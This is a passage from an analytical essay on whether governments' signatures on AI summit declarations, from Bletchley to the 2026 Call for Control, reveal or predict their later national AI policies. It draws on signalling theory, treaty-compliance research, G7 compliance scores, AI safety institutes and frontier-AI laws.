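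Trump's remarks are better evidence of the American position than the country's absence from the list of signatories. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that, the day after the Call was published, he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* added that the White House was wary of any measure that might cause American firms to lose ground to their Chinese rivals. Trump was not talking about the Call, but the international institution it proposes is plainly the sort of scheme he meant. China's absence has no comparable explanation.

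Britain's absence is more puzzling because its prime minister seemed to agree with the text. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported for the Press Association on 22 September that the government was under pressure to sign. That evening, Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, acting as an "honest broker". A broker has some reason not to sign a text that two of the main parties have not accepted. Burnham also had a reason to avoid annoying Washington, because he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech. Stan notes that he gave no further detail of the partnership.

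On 9 November, Burnham joined Macron's call on AI. The Prime Minister's Office summary, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), reports that he thanked Macron, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and described his G20 plans, but it does not mention signing anything. Britain was on the Dutch list by the next morning. The government may have been waiting for clearance when the press office wrote the summary, or may have preferred not to draw attention to a text that the United States had not signed.

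Three weeks later, Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Call for Control contains almost the same principle, so his earlier absence from the signatories was no sign that he rejected it. He may have objected to another part of the Call, such as mandatory testing or the new institution, or to who else had or hadn't signed.

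A government's absence from the signatories is a poor guide to what its companies will accept. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without their government, while Google and Meta did not sign. In Seoul, Chinese companies had also signed without their government.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. A costly signal is an act whose consequences would deter someone who didn't mean it. For example, any manufacturer can claim that its washing machines are reliable, but a maker of bad machines would lose money on a ten-year guarantee, so buyers can learn more from the guarantee than from the claim.

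In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments make their signals costly. They can sink costs by spending money or effort they won't get back, for instance on building a laboratory to test AI models. Or they can tie their hands by making a promise so publicly that breaking it would hurt them. Most AI declarations do very little of either, because the host pays for the summit and the promises are vague enough that voters would struggle to notice a breach.

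A statement that doesn't bind the speaker can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road gain nothing by lying about which side they'll take. Similarly, governments that want to compare reports of AI incidents have little reason to lie about which categories they plan to use. But a government that wants a reputation for caution but also wants its companies to stay ahead has reason to sign a declaration it doesn't intend to act on.

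A British law on frontier AI would be a stronger signal than any of these signatures, because ministers would have to use parliamentary time on it and face opposition from companies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in the article thought this was overstated, since training on unlicensed material normally exposes a developer to civil lawsuits and is unlikely to be a crime.

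Refusing to sign can also harm a government. Britain had founded the summit series at Bletchley, so its refusal in Paris damaged a reputation it had worked for. The Trump administration lost little at home by refusing a text about inclusion and sustainability, and probably gained from it. The British refusal is therefore better evidence of a strong motive. But it doesn't show what the motive was, because the damage would have been the same whether Britain wanted to please Washington or was concerned about national security.

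### When a refusal reveals more than a signature

As a simplified example, suppose 100 governments can sign a declaration, and 40 of them are serious about restricting dangerous AI. An outsider can't tell which 40. The table shows what the outsider can learn from the list of signatories in three cases.

| Type of text | Serious governments that sign (of 40) | Others that sign (of 60) | Serious share of signatories | Serious share of non-signatories |
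|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38 | 54 | 41% | 25% |
| Easy, and too weak for some serious governments | 36 | 54 | 40% | 40% |
| Demanding | 24 | 6 | 80% | 23% |

With the easy text, which nearly everyone signs, a signature raises the outsider's estimate only from 40% to 41%, while a refusal lowers it to 25%. With the demanding text, which few sign, a signature raises it to 80% and a refusal lowers it to 23%. The average across signatories and non-signatories must still be 40%, so the estimate for the smaller group has to lie further from that figure. The rarer response is therefore more informative.

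In the middle row, some serious governments refuse because the text is too weak. Serious governments are then as common among the refusers as among the signatories, so an observer can learn nothing from a refusal about whether a government is serious. The Paris refusals were roughly like this. One government objected that the text did too much and the other that it did too little, and an outsider couldn't have told the two refusals apart without their stated reasons.

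The calculation works only if the outsider counts governments that had the chance to sign. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi and 90 have now signed, so signing was normal and China's and America's signatures carry little information. A missing signature could have been more informative, but every leading AI power signed.

By contrast, few countries signed the autumn texts early. At most 26 had signed the Call for Control within its first week, and nine had signed the Paris Call by its second day. Trump's speech had made the American absence from both predictable, so outsiders learn little from it. Britain's signature on the Paris Call is more informative, because Britain had not signed the Call for Control at launch and signing in November meant differing from Washington on civilian AI. But the government did so little to publicise the signature that it is a weaker signal than it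 might have been.

These governments will face a different choice during Britain's G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards against losing control of AI but needs American and Chinese support. The G20 normally works by consensus, so a reluctant government has to accept the text, block it or get its dissent written in, rather than simply not signing. G20 leaders recorded a dissent on climate in Hamburg in 2017. Their declaration took note of the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the other members used it to declare the agreement irreversible.

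## Does the wording predict later national policy?

When a government signs a declaration and later passes a matching law, the signature may not have influenced the law. The government may have already planned the law and signed because signing required no change in its plans. Political scientists call this screening, because the agreement separates states that were already going to act a certain way from those that weren't. The other possibility is constraining, where a state acts differently because it signed.

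Whether a declaration constrains its signatories or only screens for governments that already intended to comply, the record is the same, a signature followed by a policy that fits it. Someone who only wants a forecast may not care about the difference, since a declaration that only screens can still help to predict policy. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants firmer wording, because if declarations only screen, firmer wording will lose signatories without changing what any government does. The Helsinki Final Act probably did constrain some of its signatories, but one case can't show how often that happens.

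### What studies of treaties have found

Most of the careful research is about binding treaties. By the mid-1990s, several scholars had found that states usually keep their agreements even though others rarely punish violations, and some concluded that punishment was unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that this doesn't follow, because governments choose their agreements. A good record of keeping them may only mean that governments rarely agree to anything hard. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district, which cut rehearsals, make about as many mistakes as those in a district that didn't. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but orchestras with less time to rehearse pick easier music.

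Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the states signed, or from the trend beforehand, and admit that both estimates are crude.

In their example, two states each charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain from cutting them, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other complies. The only penalty for cheating is that the other state raises its own tariffs again for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the retaliation lasts two periods, but no treaty that cuts them by more than about 37% holds even if the retaliation lasts forever. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the general result is that agreements that require bigger changes need stronger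 punishment to hold. A government that breaks an AI declaration faces some embarrassment at most, so by this reasoning it will keep only the promises it has little incentive to break. The reasoning doesn't apply where states have no wish to cheat, for instance when they are agreeing on common categories for AI incidents.

The best-known test uses Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which commits members not to restrict everyday international payments, such as those for imports. Members choose when to accept this obligation. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that members that had accepted it were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for other differences between countries. Von Stein reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005).

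In the raw data, countries restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations after they had accepted Article VIII, and in 76% of the observations where they hadn't. But the share of countries with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over about the four years before acceptance. Statistically, countries that were about to accept behaved just like countries that already had. This was partly the IMF's doing, because it encouraged members to remove their restrictions and then urged those that had done so to sign. After adjusting for causes that can't be measured, such as how much a government values sound economic policy, von Stein concluded that the legal obligation had little effect of its own.

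Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, and that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. The first point seems right. Some governments may have lifted restrictions early so that they could sign, in which case the treaty affected them before they signed. AI declarations have less of this effect, because nobody checks a government's policies before adding it to the list of signatories.

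Evidence on non-binding promises is thinner. Hudson (2015), in *Complying with Global Summit Climate Change Commitments*, wrote during the Paris climate conference that there was very little systematic, independent evidence on whether governments keep the promises they make at UN summits. For the G20, *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* compares features of pledges that summits can control and finds that the most plausible causes of better compliance are more binding language and a separate meeting of ministers on the same subject. But governments probably accept binding language most readily for things they have already decided to do, which would be screening again. The compliance scores used in such studies also have problems.

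### The G7 compliance scores

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored governments' compliance with G7 promises since 1996. Its volunteers now pick 20 commitments from each summit and search public sources for what the seven governments and the EU did about them over the following year. Full compliance scores +1, partial compliance 0, and inaction or contrary action −1. The group averages the eight scores and converts the result to a percentage, with +1 as 100% and −1 as 0%. On a 2025 promise to sustain AI adoption programmes for small businesses, for example, six members got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0, for an average of 0.75, or 88%.

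Governments score very well on AI by this measure. Kirton (2025), who directs the group that produces the scores, reports in *G7 AI Governance* that compliance with AI commitments has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects. Kirton concludes that what leaders promise at summits "their governments then do back home".

The 92% average comes from four of the 127 commitments on AI and quantum technology. A 2018 commitment on retraining workers scored 75%, and a 2019 commitment to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" scored 100%. The 2023 score is also 100%, but the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) covers 20 of that summit's 653 commitments and none specifically on AI, so the figure must come from a separate assessment. Adding the three AI commitments that the group's final reports on the 2024 and 2025 summits cover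 lowers the average only slightly, to about 91%. None of the scored commitments with published wording concerns dangerous capabilities. *G7 France*, a volume on the Evian summit, gives a lower average of 74% for digital and AI commitments together, from 22 assessments.

The scoring can also be forgiving. In 2024, G7 leaders promised to ensure that AI promotes inclusion and equal opportunity at work. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) requires four "strong actions" for full marks. The American entry includes a subsidy for a South Korean company's chip factory in Indiana, a national security memorandum and a taskforce on testing models for security risks, which have little to do with inclusion at work. It also notes that the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Under the scoring guidelines, cancelling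 earlier measures can count as contradicting the commitment and earn −1. The analyst decided that the repeals did not outweigh everything else and gave the United States +1.

It is also unclear whether summit promises cause the actions counted as compliance. The G7 Research Group's *Compliance Coding Manual* lists "inferred causality" under its concept of compliance, but a measure that a government announces after a summit may have been in its budget for years. A government as large as that of the United States will take four actions on almost any broad subject in a year, whether or not its leader promised anything. The scores include no comparison with governments that made no promise.

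Compliance scores for the 2025 G7 summit suggest that vague promises do better. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave all eight members full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity". The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria, a specific document whose existence can be checked. Twenty commitments are too few to prove anything, but this is the pattern we would expect if vague promises are easier to keep.

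China, India and South Korea are not in the G7. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) covers them, but the AI promise it assesses, to "work together" to share the technology's benefits and reduce its risks, is so broad that almost any government could probably meet it.

### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

A promise with a deadline is easier to check. The Seoul ministers, for instance, aimed to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit in February 2025.

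The deadline passed without any joint thresholds. Some preparatory work took place, including an OECD public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024. But the Paris statement does not mention thresholds, and the Call for Control, nineteen months later, still left them undefined.

Some governments did put numbers into their rules, but these measure the computation used to train a model, not how much danger is too much, which the ministers had promised to work out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators use computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities because people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or released. Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10²⁵. Developers whose models exceed the threshold have extra duties, such as reporting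 to the government or assessing risks. Both thresholds also predate the ministers' promise, since Biden signed his order in October 2023 and EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement in Seoul.

The promise could lapse quietly because the ministers did not make any one body responsible for the proposals, and the next host, France, had little interest in the subject.

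Companies did better with the same deadline. In Seoul, sixteen of them promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do as a model approached them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three were mostly promising what they already did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit opened. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. Several other signatories missed the deadline.

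The two promises differ partly in difficulty. Each company had to write down its own limits, whereas the ministers needed 27 countries and the EU to agree on common ones.

### The spread of AI safety institutes

The Bletchley signatories said they would build "risk-based policies" at home, develop public sector capability and support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI, but they set no deadlines. The most visible development afterwards was the creation of AI safety institutes. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body by October 2024.

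| Jurisdiction | How the body began | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | announced in November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan | February 2024 | unclear |
| EU | AI Office, early 2024, designed from 2021 | €46.5 million to set up |
| Canada | funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million |
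| Singapore | existing research centre, given the role in May 2024 | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| France | evaluation centre, by October 2024 | unclear |

Britain set up its taskforce half a year before the Bletchley Declaration, the EU created its office through its own legislation, and Singapore gave a new role to a centre it had already funded. Japan and Canada better fit the idea that declarations constrain later policy, since both acted after signing. Araujo and colleagues say that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes.

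That influence can't have come from the wording, because the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention institutes. Other governments copied a British organisation that they could see working, and the summits gave them an occasion to announce their own. Signing the declaration was also a poor predictor of which countries would set up an institute. Only six of the 28 countries that signed it in 2023 had one eleven months later. All six were among the ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

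The network of institutes that the Seoul leaders agreed on moved quickly from text to practice. The American entry in Rudolph and MacKellar's report records its launch in November 2024, along with a joint test of AI models by the American, British and Singaporean bodies. (The entry counts both as evidence of equal opportunities at work.)

The institutes have also lasted better than the rules. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but kept the American institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Araujo and colleagues note that the first three institutes had no regulatory powers, which may be why a government hostile to regulation was willing to keep one.

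### Signatures and laws in eight jurisdictions

The table shows which of the four main summit texts eight governments signed, and their binding rules for advanced AI. Most of the entries on rules are based on *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026), which compares all of these governments except Canada as of August 2026. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are too recent to have affected any law.

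| Government | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Binding rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | no | yes | dropped: reporting duties in the 2023 executive order; no federal statute |
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | no | yes | none for frontier AI, though the government elected in 2024 had promised a law |
| EU | yes | yes | yes | yes | gained: duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; delayed: several duties for high-risk uses |
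| China | yes | no | yes | yes | had: rules for public generative AI services since August 2023 |
| India | yes | yes | yes | yes | none for frontier AI; a data protection law |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | gained: a 2025 act without penalties for companies |
| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes | gained: a general AI act, in force since January 2026 |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes | yes | dropped: an AI bill that lapsed in January 2025 |

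Among the eight governments, those that signed more texts do not tend to have more rules. Five signed all four. Of these, the EU and South Korea have binding duties with penalties, Japan has a law that relies on guidance and publicity, and India and Canada have no binding rules for frontier AI. China did not sign the Seoul text but has had binding rules for longer than any of the five.

The order of events also favours screening. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, China's rules took effect about ten weeks before Bletchley, and South Korean legislators were already working on versions of their act before the summit. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. It required developers of the largest models to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The declaration can't have caused the executive order, though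 the date of the summit may have affected when the White House finished it. In a joint statement also issued on 30 October, the G7 (2023) looked forward to the British summit, so several governments seem to have been working to the same calendar.

American policy again changed first in 2025. President Trump revoked the order in January, and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement three weeks later.

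Britain is the clearest case of strong wording that did not lead to law. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it hosted the Bletchley summit but chose not to regulate the development of frontier models.

The summit texts do reflect the general policy mood. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the Paris and New Delhi summits as a move away from governance and safety towards innovation. In the same period, the United States revoked its order, Canada's bill lapsed, Britain introduced no law and the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

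American states moved in the opposite direction. California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, seven months after the United States declined to sign in Paris and five months before the country signed a text in New Delhi that doesn't mention safety. Since January 2026, the California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027 and will be the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

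These states do not take part in the summits. A forecast based on the declarations' wording or the American signature would have been badly wrong about the rules American developers would face in 2027.

### Did the companies' promises leave more trace?

The state laws do resemble one summit text, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul. California requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they reduce the risks, which is close to what the sixteen companies had promised. The legislature wrote in the act that major developers were already producing such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough.

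The same idea appears in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of the most capable models for a "safety and security framework". Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) say in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the Code built on commitments from earlier summits. They were writing before the Paris summit, when the Code was still a draft, and they had some reason to think well of the series because organisers of previous summits contributed to their work. But the final Code, published in July 2025, fits their claim.

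The governments' own promises have not led to comparable laws. The Seoul ministers intended to develop thresholds for severe risk together, but no law seems to contain a threshold that several governments developed jointly. In California, each developer sets its own threshold.

One reason may be that the company text describes conduct. A legislator can turn a sentence about what a developer will do into law by changing "will" to "shall" and adding a fine, but can't do that with a sentence in which governments resolve to cooperate. Who signed a text may matter less than whose conduct it describes, because the G7 code, which governments wrote for companies, also seems to have influenced later law. In 2023 the code asked developers to share information about incidents, and incident reporting is now compulsory in California and under the AI Act. But legislators could have got the idea elsewhere,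 because industries such as aviation had incident reporting long before these laws.

A less flattering reason is that legislators find it easiest to require what the largest companies already do. If so, Downs and colleagues' objection applies to the laws as well as the declarations. But the laws also bind companies that never volunteered, and a company can't withdraw from them when a competitor gets ahead.

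Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. The same specialists often advise companies, help governments prepare summits and comment on draft laws. Velasco and colleagues, for example, include staff of Google DeepMind, several universities and policy institutes. Such people can carry a phrase from a company's policy into a statute without anyone consulting a summit text. To show that the Seoul commitments mattered, one would need to find references to them in legislative records, or evidence that legislators chose their wording over an available alternative.

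### What a proper test would need

A convincing test would have to start before governments sign. Researchers would list the bills, budgets and institutes each government already had in preparation, much as von Stein looked at payment restrictions in the years before acceptance. They would pick out the promises specific enough that a government could clearly break them, and have people who don't know the outcome judge what would count as keeping them.

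They would also need similar governments that didn't sign, ideally for reasons unrelated to AI policy. New Zealand, which was absent from Bletchley and signed later, is nearly such a case, but it has no frontier developers to regulate. The governments that do have frontier developers hardly differ in what they signed, since all eight in the table signed both the first text and the last.

Even with more variation, eight cases would be too few to reliably show a link between signatures and binding rules. If all five governments that signed everything had binding rules and the other three had none, the evidence would be fairly persuasive, because chance alone would produce that pattern only once in 56 tries. But if one of the five had no rules and one of the three did, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong 16 times in 56, or 29% of the time. The pattern in the real table looks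 much weaker than that.

The cases aren't independent either, because governments copy one another, and the EU's single law covers 27 countries that signed separately. Three years is also a short time for legislation. The AI Act took longer than that to go from proposal to entry into force, so a law inspired by Bletchley might only now be reaching a parliament.

The Paris Call's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers offers a better test than most of whether wording predicts policy, if someone records now which signatories already have such channels. France, Finland and the Netherlands already have to protect people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so their channels will be weak evidence that the promise changed anything. A new channel in Bahrain or Canada would be stronger evidence. A researcher could check in a few days which signatories have opened one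 by the next AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027.
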